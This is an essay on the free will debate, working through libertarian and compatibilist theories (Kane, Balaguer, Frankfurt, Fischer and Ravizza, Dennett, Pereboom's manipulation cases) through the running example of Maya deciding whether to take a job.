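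Nothing about Maya up to the moment of choice explains why a given replay is one of the 700 in which she accepts rather than one of the 300 in which she declines. Her reasons, character, mood, intelligence and the effort she has put into thinking are the same in all of them. Her interest in the work may explain why she accepts so often, and her attachment to her father why she sometimes declines. Together they explain why she never does something absurd, such as joining a circus, but they don't explain why she makes one choice rather than the other in a particular replay.

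Mackie presents the same difficulty without God, by comparing an agent with a twin in another possible world who has exactly the same past but chooses the opposite. She calls this the problem of luck and distinguishes it from the problem of control, which she illustrates with another of van Inwagen's examples. Jane is deciding whether to confess to a lie. An electrical pulse in her brain is approaching a fork, and she will confess if it goes left and stay silent if it goes right. Jane can't make the pulse go left, because then its going left would be determined. In general, controlling the outcome of a process would mean determining it, so nobody can control the outcome of an undetermined process.

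The replays establish somewhat less than they seem to. Maya accepts in 700 of them, which shows that she had about a 70 per cent chance of accepting, but the libertarian had already said that her decision was undetermined. Concluding that the decision merely happened to her takes a further step. Calude and colleagues add that "random" may describe a result and not the process behind it. Maya's answers in the replays might be as patternless as coin tosses, and this would not show that she lacked control over any of them.

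Libertarians still have to explain what the control consists in. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that they cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would count as exercises of free will. Suppose someone has put a device in Maya's brain that contains a radioactive atom and has a 70 per cent chance of making her accept. A spectator could not tell a thousand replays of the evening with the device from a thousand replays of the original evening. The fact that her own decision is undetermined does not distinguish the two cases, because the device's output is undetermined too.

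### Does control need determination?

Some philosophers have concluded that free will requires determinism. Hobart (1934; a pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller) gives the classic argument in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*. When we reproach ourselves by saying "How selfish!" or "How thoughtless!", we attribute a bad character to ourselves, and we can do so only because we think the act came from that character. An act that did not come from a person's character would be no evidence of what she is like, so it would be no ground for praising or blaming her. Hobart compares an undetermined volition to one that a demon has thrown into her mind, or to her legs suddenly springing up and carrying her where she does not prefer to go.

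Hobart also thinks that indeterminism would take away the meaning of "I can". He holds a version of the conditional analysis of ability, on which Maya's power to decline consists in a law connecting what she prefers with what she decides. Without such a law, she cannot say beforehand that she is able to go either way, only that she does not know which way she will go. This analysis again faces the difficulty about people who can't bring themselves to choose, but the argument about character does not depend on the analysis.

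He does not say that determinism is true. He allows that there may be small exceptions to it, but argues that so far as they affect our choices, they are no gain to freedom but "sheer loss of it".

His comparisons fit Maya's jerking arm much better than her decision. The man whose legs carry him off goes somewhere he doesn't want to go, and the demon's suggestion has nothing to do with what its victim cares about. But in the 300 replays in which Maya declines, she does so because she wants to stay near her father, and that wish is as much a part of her character as her interest in the work. Hobart could answer that her character, which is the same in every replay, doesn't explain why she chooses one option rather than the other, and that she deserves neither credit nor blame for that difference. This narrower objection is the same as the one based on the replays.

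Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, calls his position "Requiredism". In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), he writes that choice, control and moral responsibility require determinism, or "at least some patches of determinism within the universe". A person can choose, plan and act to bring about a future she desires only if the world has some order, at least in the parts she controls.

This seems right about utter chaos, but there is a lot of room between chaos and determinism. Maya needs her letter to state what she has decided, and she needs the post to deliver it. A postal service that loses one letter in ten thousand by pure chance is good enough. Determinism doesn't guarantee reliability either, since a deterministic postal service might lose half the letters. Control requires that things usually go as one intends, which they can do even if the past and the laws of nature don't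 fix everything. To add the qualification about patches is more or less to concede the point.

The effect of indeterminism depends on when it occurs. If it comes after the decision, so that Maya decides to accept and finds her hand writing a refusal, it can only reduce her control over what she does. If it comes well before the decision, it may not. Daniel Dennett in 1978 and Alfred Mele in 1995 developed models in which chance plays a part in the deliberation. It might be undetermined, for example, whether Maya happens to remember her father's illness last winter, but once her thoughts are complete they determine what she chooses. Hobart's argument does not seem to count against such a model, because the choice still comes from her. But the model does not give her what most libertarians want, since by the time she chooses there is only one thing she can do. Balaguer knows of nobody who has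 endorsed such a view.

The disputed case is indeterminism at the moment of choice. Compatibilists often say that it would destroy control, but Mackie thinks that most of them should not, because they are sure that people have free will but not that determinism is true. If an undetermined choice could not be free, they would have to admit that they don't know which of our choices are free, because nobody knows which are undetermined. She suggests that they say instead that Jane may act freely whichever way she decides, provided that she has good reasons for each option and that nobody coerces or manipulates her. Jane would then be free despite the indeterminism, much as Alan was free despite the chance that he would drop dead.

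Indeterminism of this kind also would not make people behave like lunatics, though A. J. Ayer seems to have thought it would. All the options open to them might be reasonable. In some cases the alternative to deciding now might just be putting the decision off.

### What a libertarian has to show

A libertarian can't rest content with the claim that indeterminism is harmless, because she thinks that free will depends on it. The best statement of what she needs is probably the definition in Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*. A person is L-free, short for libertarian-free, if she makes at least some decisions that meet three conditions:

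- The decision is undetermined.
- The decision is appropriately non-random, which means that the agent herself made it, for example by being its source or by controlling which option she chose.
- The indeterminacy is relevant to the non-randomness, in that it generates it, secures it or increases it.

The last condition excludes a kind of freedom that would satisfy no libertarian. Suppose that Maya's desires always make her choice at least 99.99999 per cent probable. Her decisions are then undetermined, and they are hers because they come from her desires. But they would be just as much hers if there were no chance of her choosing otherwise. Balaguer calls this being virtually Hume-free, after the compatibilist David Hume. A compatibilist could accept this kind of freedom. A genuinely libertarian theory must explain both how the agent controls an undetermined choice and what the indeterminism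 contributes.

### Trying to do two things

Robert Kane's theory is the best-known one that doesn't rely on a special kind of causation. He begins by arguing that chance does not always cancel responsibility. In his example, a man in a rage slams his arm down on a glass table, and undetermined events in his nerves make it a matter of chance whether he hits it hard enough to break it. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that it might not have, because he was trying to break it and succeeded.

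Kane then applies this to decisions. He thinks our fundamental free choices, which he calls self-forming actions, occur when we have strong motives for incompatible options. On his account, Maya is making two efforts at once, one to choose the new job and one to choose to stay. Each effort interferes with the other, so it is undetermined which will succeed. But whichever does, she will have brought about something she was trying to bring about, for reasons she had. She has what Kane calls plural voluntary control, the ability to bring about either option on purpose, when she wills to, for the reasons for which she wills to, and without compulsion.

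In this theory, Maya's control comes from her efforts, each of which she directs towards a goal, as she might in a deterministic world. The indeterminism is a hindrance that the successful effort has to overcome, and Kane concedes that it leaves her with "diminished control over each option considered separately". He wants it anyway because, if one effort had been bound to succeed, the outcome would have depended entirely on what she was already like, and ultimately on causes that existed before she did. Through undetermined choices she helps to form her own character. Kane doesn't need all free choices to be undetermined, because her later choices can be free even if the character she helped to form determines them.

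But the man was trying to do only one thing. If he had been trying equally hard to break the table and to spare it, we would be less confident that he controlled what happened to it. Maya will succeed in one of her efforts and fail in the other, whatever happens. The theory explains why neither outcome is an accident like the jerk of her arm, but it does not seem to explain how she controls which one occurs.

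Balaguer (2012), in *Replies to McKenna, Pereboom, and Kane*, doubts that Kane's competing efforts are necessary. Balaguer might think briefly about two options, feel torn and pick one, while Kane agonises over the same choice until his efforts compete as the theory describes. It is hard to see why Kane's choice would be any more his own than Balaguer's. The theory also requires two such processes in the brain whenever someone makes a self-forming choice, which is a substantial empirical claim.

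### The agent as a cause

The free-will sceptic Derk Pereboom raises the disappearing-agent objection against all theories of this type. If Maya's reasons leave it open whether she will accept, and nothing else causes her to accept, then nothing, including Maya, settles whether she will. To be in control, she must cause the choice to go one way and not the other.

Agent-causal libertarians agree, and say that she does. They think that besides the ordinary causation of one event by another there is a kind in which the cause is a person, and that it can't be reduced to the ordinary kind. When Maya accepts, the cause is Maya herself, rather than her desire or her thinking about the job, which are states and events. This lets them answer the argument about Jane's pulse. They accept that to control an outcome is to determine it, so nobody controls an outcome that nothing determines. But they say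 an agent may still determine an outcome that earlier events and the laws do not, because she is not an event.

Here the control lies entirely in the agent's causing her choice, and indeterminism makes room for it. On the usual view, if earlier events had already determined what Maya would choose, there would be nothing left for her to settle. (Ned Markosian, as we saw, disagrees.)

Agent causation may not solve the problem of luck. Maya causes herself to accept in 700 replays and to decline in the other 300. Everything about her before the choice is the same in all of them, so Mackie asks why it isn't a matter of luck which one she causes. Balaguer makes a similar complaint. Pereboom asks what caused the decision, and the answer is that Maya did. But her causing it seems to be a further event, and we can ask what caused that. Agent-causal libertarians will say that nothing did, which only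 moves the question back a step.

Hobart had already compared this sort of agent-causal theory to a story about a German pastor who explained to his villagers how a locomotive worked. When he had finished, they said that they understood, but "there's a horse inside, isn't there?" Anyone who explains a decision by saying that an inner self makes it must then explain how the inner self decides. The comparison is slightly unfair, because agent-causal libertarians say that the whole person causes the decision, not a smaller person inside her. They can also say that explanation has to stop somewhere and that a person's causing something is a natural place for it to stop. But many libertarians, including van Inwagen, find this kind of causation too mysterious to be satisfactory.

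A smaller group, the non-causal libertarians, holds that free choices have no cause at all. They don't need to posit a special kind of causation, but this leaves them even less able to explain how Maya makes her choice turn out one way rather than another.

### The decision as the undetermined event

Balaguer's own theory concerns what he calls torn decisions. In these, a person has reasons for two or more options, has no conscious belief about which is best, and decides while still feeling torn. He thinks people make a few every day, about what to eat for breakfast or whether to go for a beer, and occasionally make one about something serious, such as whether to take a good job in a city they dislike. Indeterminism is not part of the definition. We know from experience that we make torn decisions, but whether any are undetermined is an empirical question.

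The indeterminacy he has in mind requires that, given the complete state of the world and all the laws of nature, the tied options be roughly equally probable at the moment of choice, about 0.5 each if there are two. It also requires that nothing else have a significant causal influence on which one the person chooses. Other things may be determined, including that she will decide now and that she will choose one of these two.

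So Maya's 700 acceptances in a thousand replays do not fit. If she feels completely torn and yet has a 70 per cent chance of accepting, something outside her conscious reasons must be influencing her, perhaps an unconscious wish to get away from home. Balaguer would say that her decision is then only partly L-free. If she leans towards the job, her decision is not a torn one. Balaguer builds his argument on torn decisions because they are the simpler case, but he doesn't deny that other decisions can be free. Suppose instead that Maya is completely torn and accepts in about 500 replays.

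In that case, according to Balaguer, her choice was conscious, intentional and purposeful, and it flowed from her conscious reasons, which caused it without determining it. He adds that once she was torn and about to decide, nothing outside her conscious reasons and thought significantly influenced which option she chose. He thinks that because she did it and nothing made her do it, she was the author of the decision and controlled it. He also thinks this reverses the luck objection, since critics say that indeterminism makes a choice random, while he says that the right kind of indeterminism guarantees that it is not.

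One might object that undetermined quantum events in her brain really settled the matter. Balaguer agrees that they did, but says this could happen in two ways. The quantum events might occur first and then cause Maya to choose the job, in which case she did not settle anything. Or they might be parts of the choice. He assumes that a decision is an event in the brain and, like any other large physical event, consists of very many small ones. If the probabilities are still even when she begins to choose, no earlier event has settled the matter, so the quantum events that settle it must be part of the choice itself. Saying that her choice settled the matter is then no more a mistake than saying that a baseball broke a window, although the baseball's particles broke it too.

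This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the atoms made the choice instead of Maya. It also distinguishes her choice from the device with the radioactive atom, because that atom decays before she chooses and its decay isn't part of her choice. But it does not answer the question about the replays. In each replay her choice settles what happens next, but nothing settles which choice she makes, so Pereboom would say that she has still disappeared.

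Balaguer replies that there are different kinds of control. If control requires the agent to cause her choice to go one way, then Maya doesn't have it. But she has another kind, in which her conscious choice settles the matter, and he claims only that this kind is interesting and worth wanting. He thinks that whether people mean this by "control" is just a question about words.

Is indeterminism worth wanting? When the reasons for two options seem equal, a person might as well toss a coin, but tossing a coin is different from making up one's own mind, and determinism would make it hard to do the latter in a torn decision. If Maya's conscious reasons are evenly balanced and determinism is true, something other than those reasons must tip the balance, perhaps an unconscious impulse or an event in her brain that has nothing to do with the job. On Balaguer's account, indeterminism ensures that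 nothing of this sort takes away her control, but it does not produce that control. Her control comes from choosing consciously, on purpose and for reasons, all of which a compatibilist would recognise. Indeterminism removes a rival influence without giving Maya a larger part in the decision.

The benefit is also limited to ties between options. Balaguer thinks that when a person is certain which option is best, her decision is determined or nearly so, and that this is good. Free choices in his sense are therefore fairly rare, though less rare than if only grave dilemmas counted.

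Even if Balaguer is right that torn decisions would be L-free if they were undetermined in this way, it doesn't follow that any of them are undetermined in this way. He thinks we currently have no good reason to believe or disbelieve that they are. The feeling of being free is not evidence, because whether the probabilities are even depends on physics and on what happens in the brain. He remarks that our intuitions are about as likely to be right about this as about the number of planets orbiting Alpha Centauri. He also rejects the argument that because people are responsible for what they do, and responsibility requires L-freedom, some of our choices must be undetermined. If responsibility did require L-freedom, we could not be sure that anyone was responsible until we knew the physics.

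## Can free will be defined by deliberation and control?

On Balaguer's theory, Maya gets most of her control from choosing consciously and for reasons, which she could also do in a deterministic world. Compatibilists think free will consists in something like this, and they have tried to define it exactly since the seventeenth century. Opponents suspect that such definitions are too easy to satisfy, so it is worth asking who each one excludes.

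Imagine four evenings, each of which ends with Maya writing the same letter of acceptance:

- On the ordinary evening, she weighs the work and the pay against her father and her friends, and decides to go.
- On the evening of the threat, her new employer has promised to hurt her father unless she signs, and she signs out of fear.
- On the evening of the compulsion, she signs because she can't refuse anybody. The thought of turning down an offer fills her with such panic that she always says yes, whatever the terms, and she hates this about herself.
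- On the evening of the hypnosis, she acts on a hypnotist's suggestion that she will accept. She has forgotten the session and thinks that accepting was her own idea.

### Doing what one wills

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1654 that liberty is "the absence of all the impediments to action" except those in the agent's own nature (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He gave the example of a river, whose water is free to run down its channel but not sideways, because the banks are in the way. The water can't run uphill either, but there we say that it lacks the power, not the liberty. A person is free in the same way when nothing outside her stops her from doing what she wills. David Hume similarly defined liberty in 1748 as a power to act or not to act as one's will determines, and he thought that everybody has it "who is not a prisoner and in chains".

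Determinism is compatible with liberty of this kind, because the past can settle what Maya wills without preventing her from doing it. She would lack liberty if somebody locked her in a cellar, but she does what she wills on all four evenings, so by this definition she is free on all of them. Hobbes accepted such results. He wrote that a man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink does so willingly, and Maya's signing to protect her father seems no different. He also seems to have allowed that people with compulsions determine their own actions, because they act on their strongest desire. The hypnotist has given Maya a will to accept, and nothing stops her from acting on it.

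Hobbes has a point about the threat, because Maya does prefer signing to seeing her father hurt. Still, few people would say she took the job of her own free will. In 1954 A. J. Ayer contrasted freedom with constraint instead of causation, and counted irresistible desires as constraints. His account gives more plausible answers, but it is close to a list of exceptions. It still needs to explain what fear and panic do to Maya that an ordinary reason does not.

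One problem is that Hobbes's definition covers the freedom to act but not the will. John Locke left out the will on purpose, because he thought that asking whether a man is free to will is asking whether he can will what he wills. Anyone who took that question seriously would have to suppose an endless series of wills, each governing the one before it.

### Threats, and a man called Black

A threat is usually thought to excuse its victim because the victim could not have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues that this explanation is wrong. He describes several men who are threatened after they have already decided to do what the threat demands. We can put Maya in their place.

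Suppose a woman has decided, for her own reasons, to take a job, and then the employer threatens her to make her sign. If no threat could move her, this one doesn't affect her responsibility, but it doesn't take away her alternatives either. If she panics, forgets her decision and signs in terror, she is not responsible for signing. In a third case, the threat would have been enough to make her sign, but she signs for the reasons she already had. Frankfurt thinks we would hold her just as responsible as if nobody had threatened her. So a threat excuses a person when it leads her to act, but merely lacking an alternative does not excuse her.

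One could object that she did have an alternative, since she could have defied the employer and taken the consequences. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with the bystander mentioned earlier, Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. Jones's face always twitches when he is about to decide the other way, and if Black sees the twitch he will step in, perhaps by hypnotising Jones or manipulating his nerves directly. But Jones does not twitch. He decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. A machine or blind natural forces could play Black's role.

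Jones could not have avoided the action, but he would have done the same thing for the same reasons if Black had not been there. Frankfurt sees no reason to give moral weight to a fact that does not help explain why someone acted. He proposes that a person is not responsible for something if she did it *only* because she could not have done otherwise.

This view appeals to compatibilists because it lets them concede the Consequence Argument and still hold people responsible, depending on what actually produces their choices.

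Critics have looked for an alternative that Black left open to Jones. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out the reply that Jones has a "flicker" of freedom because he could at least have shown the sign that triggers the intervention, such as a twitch. But a twitch is something that happens to Jones, and it is hard to believe that his responsibility depends on whether he could have twitched.

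David Widerker, Carl Ginet and Robert Kane raise a more serious objection, a dilemma. If the absence of a twitch guarantees that Jones will decide as Black wants, something outside Jones's control already determines his decision, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones might decide the other way without twitching, so he has an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have since designed indeterministic versions of the story, and philosophers still argue about whether any of them works.

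Even a successful version of Frankfurt's example would show less than some of its defenders believe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Jones lacks the ability to do otherwise if everything around him, including Black, stays exactly as it is. He may still be able to do otherwise in a weaker sense, much as someone who knows how to swim has the ability to swim while locked in a room. A definition of free will may therefore still need to refer to what the agent would do in other circumstances.

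### Being moved by the right desire

In 1971 Frankfurt gave a sense to the question that Locke had thought absurd. People have desires about their own desires. Frankfurt imagines three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. One hates his addiction and struggles against it in vain. He wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to move him, so he can truly say he takes the drug against his will. Another has no view about which of his desires should win. Frankfurt calls him a wanton and thinks that animals and very young children are wantons too. Wantons may be able to reason about how to get what they want, but free will is not an issue for them. The third addict is delighted with his addiction and would renew it if it began to fade.

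On this theory, a person has free will if she can have the will she wants. She acts of her own free will if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to move her. An addict who is delighted with his addiction therefore takes the drug of his own free will, but his will is not free, because the craving would have moved him to take it even if he had not wanted it to.

On the ordinary evening, Maya is presumably content to act on her interest in the work, so she acts of her own free will. On the evening of the compulsion, she resembles the addict who struggles, so she does not act of her own free will. If she were proud of never refusing anybody, she would write the letter of her own free will even though she could not have refused. Some readers will find that hard to accept, but it agrees with Frankfurt's view of Jones.

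The threat is harder to classify. Maya wishes nobody had forced this choice on her, but since somebody has, she may be quite content to let her love for her father decide it. Whether she acts of her own free will depends on which of these attitudes we count, and the theory gives little guidance. Hypnosis raises a similar difficulty. If the hypnotist has only given her a wish to accept, she might disown it on learning where it came from. But she meets Frankfurt's condition if he has also made her glad to act on it.

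It is also unclear why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire. Many philosophers who agree with Frankfurt that some motives are more truly a person's own than others have therefore explained this ownership differently. Gary Watson ties it to a person's judgements about what is good, and Michael Bratman ties it to her policies for governing herself. On either view, Maya's panic is not her own, because she thinks it is bad and has resolved to overcome it.

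### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask instead how sensitive a choice is to reasons. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, they say that, as a first approximation, a person has the control over an action that responsibility requires if the action comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. By "mechanism" they mean only how the action came about, such as through deliberation.

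To apply the test, we keep the mechanism the same and vary the reasons. If Maya's father had fallen seriously ill that afternoon, would she have seen this as a reason to stay, and would she have stayed? These questions are about other possible situations, so it doesn't matter whether she could have declined in the actual one, and she would pass even with Black waiting in the next room.

It is hard to say how sensitive the mechanism has to be. Requiring that Maya would see every sufficient reason to decline, and act on it, is too strict. People often see a good reason and ignore it, so this would excuse everybody who acts badly from weakness of will. Requiring only one possible situation in which she would decline for a sufficient reason is too lenient. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who passes this lenient test but does not seem responsible, which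 Fischer and Ravizza call the problem of strange patterns. Similarly, suppose that Maya would turn the job down at a salary of ten thousand pounds but accept it at nine thousand, or for nothing. She responds to a reason, but we would suspect that something was wrong with her.

Fischer and Ravizza therefore set different standards for recognising reasons and acting on them. The person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. The standard for acting on them is much weaker. It is enough that in some possible situation with the same laws of nature, the same mechanism would lead her to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. This asymmetry makes sense, because someone who understands why he shouldn't steal and steals anyway is an ordinary wrongdoer, and no theory of responsibility should excuse him.

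Finally, the mechanism must be the person's own. She must see herself as an agent when she acts from it and as a fair target for praise and blame, and she must base these beliefs on appropriate evidence.

On the evening of the threat, Maya's deliberation is working well. If she learned that the employer was bluffing, she wouldn't sign. So by this definition she is in control of her actions, though nobody would blame her for signing. People who say "of her own free will" tend to conflate control over one's actions with freedom from other people's pressure. Fischer and Ravizza are concerned with control.

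Maya seems to fail the test on the evening of the compulsion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar case of Luke, who is so afraid of open spaces that no reason would get him to choose to go outside while his phobia is operating. But real phobias are seldom so absolute. If Maya could bring herself to refuse an offer when accepting it would kill her father, she would be able to respond to one sufficient reason, which is all the definition requires. A defender might say that a different mechanism would take over in such an emergency. The defender would then need a way to tell when one mechanism has replaced another, and Fischer and Ravizza leave this largely to intuition.

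The hypnotised Maya fails to meet the definition for two reasons. The suggestion would have made her accept even if the salary had been halved, and she has never come to see herself as responsible for what she does under hypnosis, because she doesn't know she is being hypnotised.

Fischer's *My Way Precis* gives a reason for wanting a theory of this kind. People reason about what to do and are morally responsible for what they do, and Fischer thinks this should not depend on what theoretical physicists conclude. Libertarians could reply that an important fact about us may depend on a discovery, just as chemical analysis may settle whether a painting is a Vermeer. But they would then have to admit, as Balaguer does, that we don't yet know whether anyone is free.

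Kokko (2025) develops the idea further in *The paradox of freedom*, explaining free will as the ability to act on one's best reasons and treating this as the real ability to do otherwise. On this view free will comes in degrees, and people are not fully free but can become freer. Kokko thinks most forms of determinism conflict with free will but, like List, looks for the threat in psychology rather than physics. A psychological law that made Maya accept every offer regardless of the reasons would make her unfree.

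### What is worth wanting

In *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984), Daniel Dennett asks what people fear they would lose if determinism were true, and whether that fear is justified.

Dennett thinks much of the fear of determinism comes from imagining it as a person. Philosophers write about puppeteers, hypnotists and wicked neurosurgeons, and it would be dreadful to be at the mercy of one of these. In Dennett's sense, to control something is to be able to drive it into whichever of its states one wants, which requires having wants and usually keeping watch and making corrections. The past does none of this, so it doesn't control Maya, just as engineers at mission control can't steer a spacecraft that has drifted out of radio contact.

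People also fear being like the digger wasp. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp never varied her routine. Her apparent prudence was a fixed procedure. Dennett answers that people are not like this, or not nearly to the same extent. They notice when they are repeating themselves, foresee trouble and avoid it, and change their habits. He holds that these are the abilities worth wanting, and that a deterministic world may contain them.

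Maya meets this standard best on the ordinary evening. On the evening of the compulsion she is a little like the wasp, though she knows it and can look for a therapist. The threat and the hypnosis both let another person steer her, which determinism by itself does not.

Dennett does not think it would be better to have the power to choose differently in exactly the same circumstances. When Martin Luther supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other," he was taking responsibility in the strongest way he could, not making an excuse. Most of us would also hope to be unable to torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars.

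Libertarians can answer, much as Kane does, that Luther's conscience was partly the product of earlier choices he might have made differently. They can also say that they want what Dennett finds not worth wanting. Dennett asks what we have reason to care about, and a good answer to that question need not settle what "free will" means.

### Not yet knowing

A compatibilist also has to explain why people feel that their choices are open, and even believe that they alone are the source of what they do. Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Source* (2008) offers an explanation, which is part of the position called Requiredism in the previous section.

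Someone planning what to do identifies several actions that she could carry out if she chose to, imagines the consequences of each, and compares them. She does not know which action she will take until she has finished, because deliberating is how she finds out. Yudkowsky thinks that the feeling of freedom comes from seeing ourselves as able to choose any of several options while not yet knowing which one we will choose. His example is a person who hesitates for agonising moments outside a burning orphanage and then runs in to save a child. All of this could happen in a deterministic brain.

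On this account, the feeling of freedom is a person's sense that she can carry out each of several actions without interference, doesn't yet know which she will take, and is judging their consequences by her own emotions and morals. Yudkowsky is willing to call this free will, but he describes it as his redefinition and usually avoids the phrase because other people will not know what he means by it.

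Maya's report can be false. On the evening of the compulsion, she may think for a while that she can refuse, and be wrong. On the evening of the hypnosis, she feels just as free as on the ordinary evening, but her emotions and morals are not determining her action in the usual way. Under threat, much depends on whether she hesitates, because Yudkowsky says the condition fails when a decision is so overwhelmingly forced that one never feels uncertain about it.

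The claim that freedom requires not knowing what one will do seems doubtful. Luther had no such uncertainty, and neither does a mother who runs without a thought into a burning house for her child. Either they are not free, which is hard to believe, or the uncertainty is part of the feeling of freedom and not of freedom itself. Defining "could" as "could if she chose to" also has a familiar problem. Keith Lehrer's man with a horror of blood could eat the red sweets if he chose to, but his horror prevents him from choosing them, so his planning might mark them as reachable when they are not.

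Yudkowsky also discusses the worry that a decision really belongs to whatever shaped the person who made it. Even if the rescuer would not have run in had her parents not taught her to help people, it doesn't follow that they made the decision. If they had raised her differently but she had somehow stood outside the orphanage with the same brain, she would have made the same choice, so her parents influence the choice only through what she is now. Events have many causes, none of which is the single true one. For example, any large asteroid could have prevented the assassination of John F. Kennedy by landing on Lee Harvey Oswald. To be the ultimate source of her actions, a person would have to create her own character without already having a character to create it with.

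The same point about the brain applies to hypnosis. If the hypnotist had done something else but Maya's brain had somehow ended up the same, she would still have accepted. So if the hypnotised Maya is less free than the ordinary one, it must be because of how her brain now works. Compatibilists generally think this, and it leads to the hardest objection they face.

### The thorough hypnotist

To the extent that the definitions later than Hobbes's exclude the hypnotised Maya, they do so because the hypnotist gives her a decision and nothing to support it. A more skilled hypnotist would also make her weigh the reasons, respond to them sensibly, approve of the desire that moves her and see herself as an agent. She would then meet every condition discussed so far, but she might still seem to be only carrying out somebody else's plan.

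Philosophers have long used this strategy. In 1963, Richard Taylor challenged definitions like Hobbes's by imagining a physiologist who can produce any volition in a man by pressing buttons. The man shoots a passer-by because he wills to, and nothing impedes him, but Taylor called him a perfect puppet. Kane challenges Frankfurt with *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community that conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. The members do whatever they want and are entirely satisfied with their wants, and the community's founder calls it the freest place on earth. Kane thinks they lack free will in a deeper sense, because their conditioners, not they, created their purposes.

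In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna gives the general form of manipulation arguments. A person manipulated into meeting the compatibilist's conditions does not act freely. She does not differ in any relevant way from a normal person who is determined to meet the same conditions. So the normal person doesn't act freely either.

Derk Pereboom's version is the best known. In all four of his cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Each time he acts in character, and the desire he acts on is one he approves of and is not irresistible. He also responds to reasons and can generally regulate his behavior by moral reasons.

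- Remote control: neuroscientists have created Plum and produce his every state, moment by moment, by something like radio. They make him go through the reasoning that leads to the murder.
- Programming: neuroscientists have created Plum but can't control him directly. They have programmed him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way, and in his circumstances this determines that he will reason his way to the murder.
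- Upbringing: Plum is an ordinary human being. Strict training at home and in his community, which began when he was too young to resist it, made him exactly as selfish as in the other cases, and again this leads to the murder.
- Ordinary determinism: Plum grew up in the normal way, is just as selfish, and kills White in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom expects us to say that the remotely controlled Plum is not responsible. He then argues that nothing relevant changes as we go down the list. Programming differs from remote control mainly in the time between what the scientists do and what Plum does. Upbringing replaces strange causes with familiar ones. Ordinary determinism extends the kind of causation already involved in upbringing to everything. If none of these changes could make Plum responsible, he is not responsible in the last case, and neither is any normal person in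 a deterministic world. Like Spinoza, Pereboom thinks people believe they are free because they are aware of their wishes and ignorant of their causes.

Alfred Mele has a simpler story. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic world, wants a man named Jones dead in thirty years. She knows the state of the world and all its laws, so she works out that a zygote with a certain makeup, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man who murders Jones at the right time. She creates the zygote in Mary and never interferes again. The zygote grows into Ernie, who meets all the compatibilist's conditions and murders Jones.

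Yudkowsky argues that the people who wrote the comics a rescuer read as a child didn't make her decision, because they never pictured the situation or agonised over it. This argument doesn't apply to Ernie, since Diana worked out exactly what he would do.

### Finding a difference

Some compatibilists agree that the manipulated Plum is not responsible but say that he differs from a normal person. McKenna calls this a soft-line reply, and Demetriou develops one in *The Soft-line Solution*. She, Mele and others object that moment-by-moment control bypasses Plum's agency altogether, so he doesn't decide to kill White, just as Taylor's puppet doesn't decide to shoot.

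According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks that the remotely controlled Plum is not responsible, because the mechanism is not his own, but that the programmed Plum may be, because the neuroscientists acted only at the beginning of his life. Others say that responsibility requires only that nobody else intentionally manipulated the agent. But natural forces could replace the neuroscientists, just as Frankfurt noticed that they could replace Black. It is odd that a murderer's responsibility should depend on whether scientists or a freak magnetic storm put his brain into a certain state.

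McKenna, although a compatibilist, thinks that most soft-line replies only postpone the difficulty, because the incompatibilist can revise the story so that the manipulated person meets whatever condition was missing. Pereboom has revised his cases to meet such complaints. If Fischer and Ravizza require that Ernie take responsibility for the way he makes decisions, Diana can choose a zygote that will grow into a man who does. To rule this out, a compatibilist would have to show that nobody could ever artificially reproduce the causes that lead a normal person to act, and McKenna sees no convincing way to show this.

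### Accepting the result

A hard-line compatibilist agrees that the cases are alike but refuses to concede that the manipulated person is not responsible. McKenna defends this position by running Pereboom's argument in reverse, starting with the Plum who grew up normally in a deterministic world. This Plum can feel remorse, pride, resentment and gratitude, and his moral development was like anybody else's. The incompatibilist can't assume that he is not responsible, because that is what the argument has to prove, so the question is open. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, it must also be an open question whether the remotely controlled Plum is responsible. McKenna thinks it is enough to cast doubt on the claim that this Plum is not responsible, and doesn't claim that he is.

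He supports this with cases from life. Nomy Arpaly has pointed out that a religious conversion, the birth of a child or a change in hormones can transform a person's values without her having any say, yet we still hold her responsible. McKenna adds the case of Ann, who as a child watched a parent die slowly during the brutal early days of chemotherapy and came to believe that life should not be squandered. She did not choose that experience, but she regards it as a source of her freedom rather than an obstacle to it.

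Pereboom replies that there are two ways of being undecided. A confirmed agnostic thinks nothing could ever settle the question, and she may well remain in doubt about every case on the list. But the proper attitude, he argues, is to be undecided and looking for considerations that would help. For someone with that attitude, the case of remote control is such a consideration, because it makes vivid what it is for outside causes to determine what a person does.

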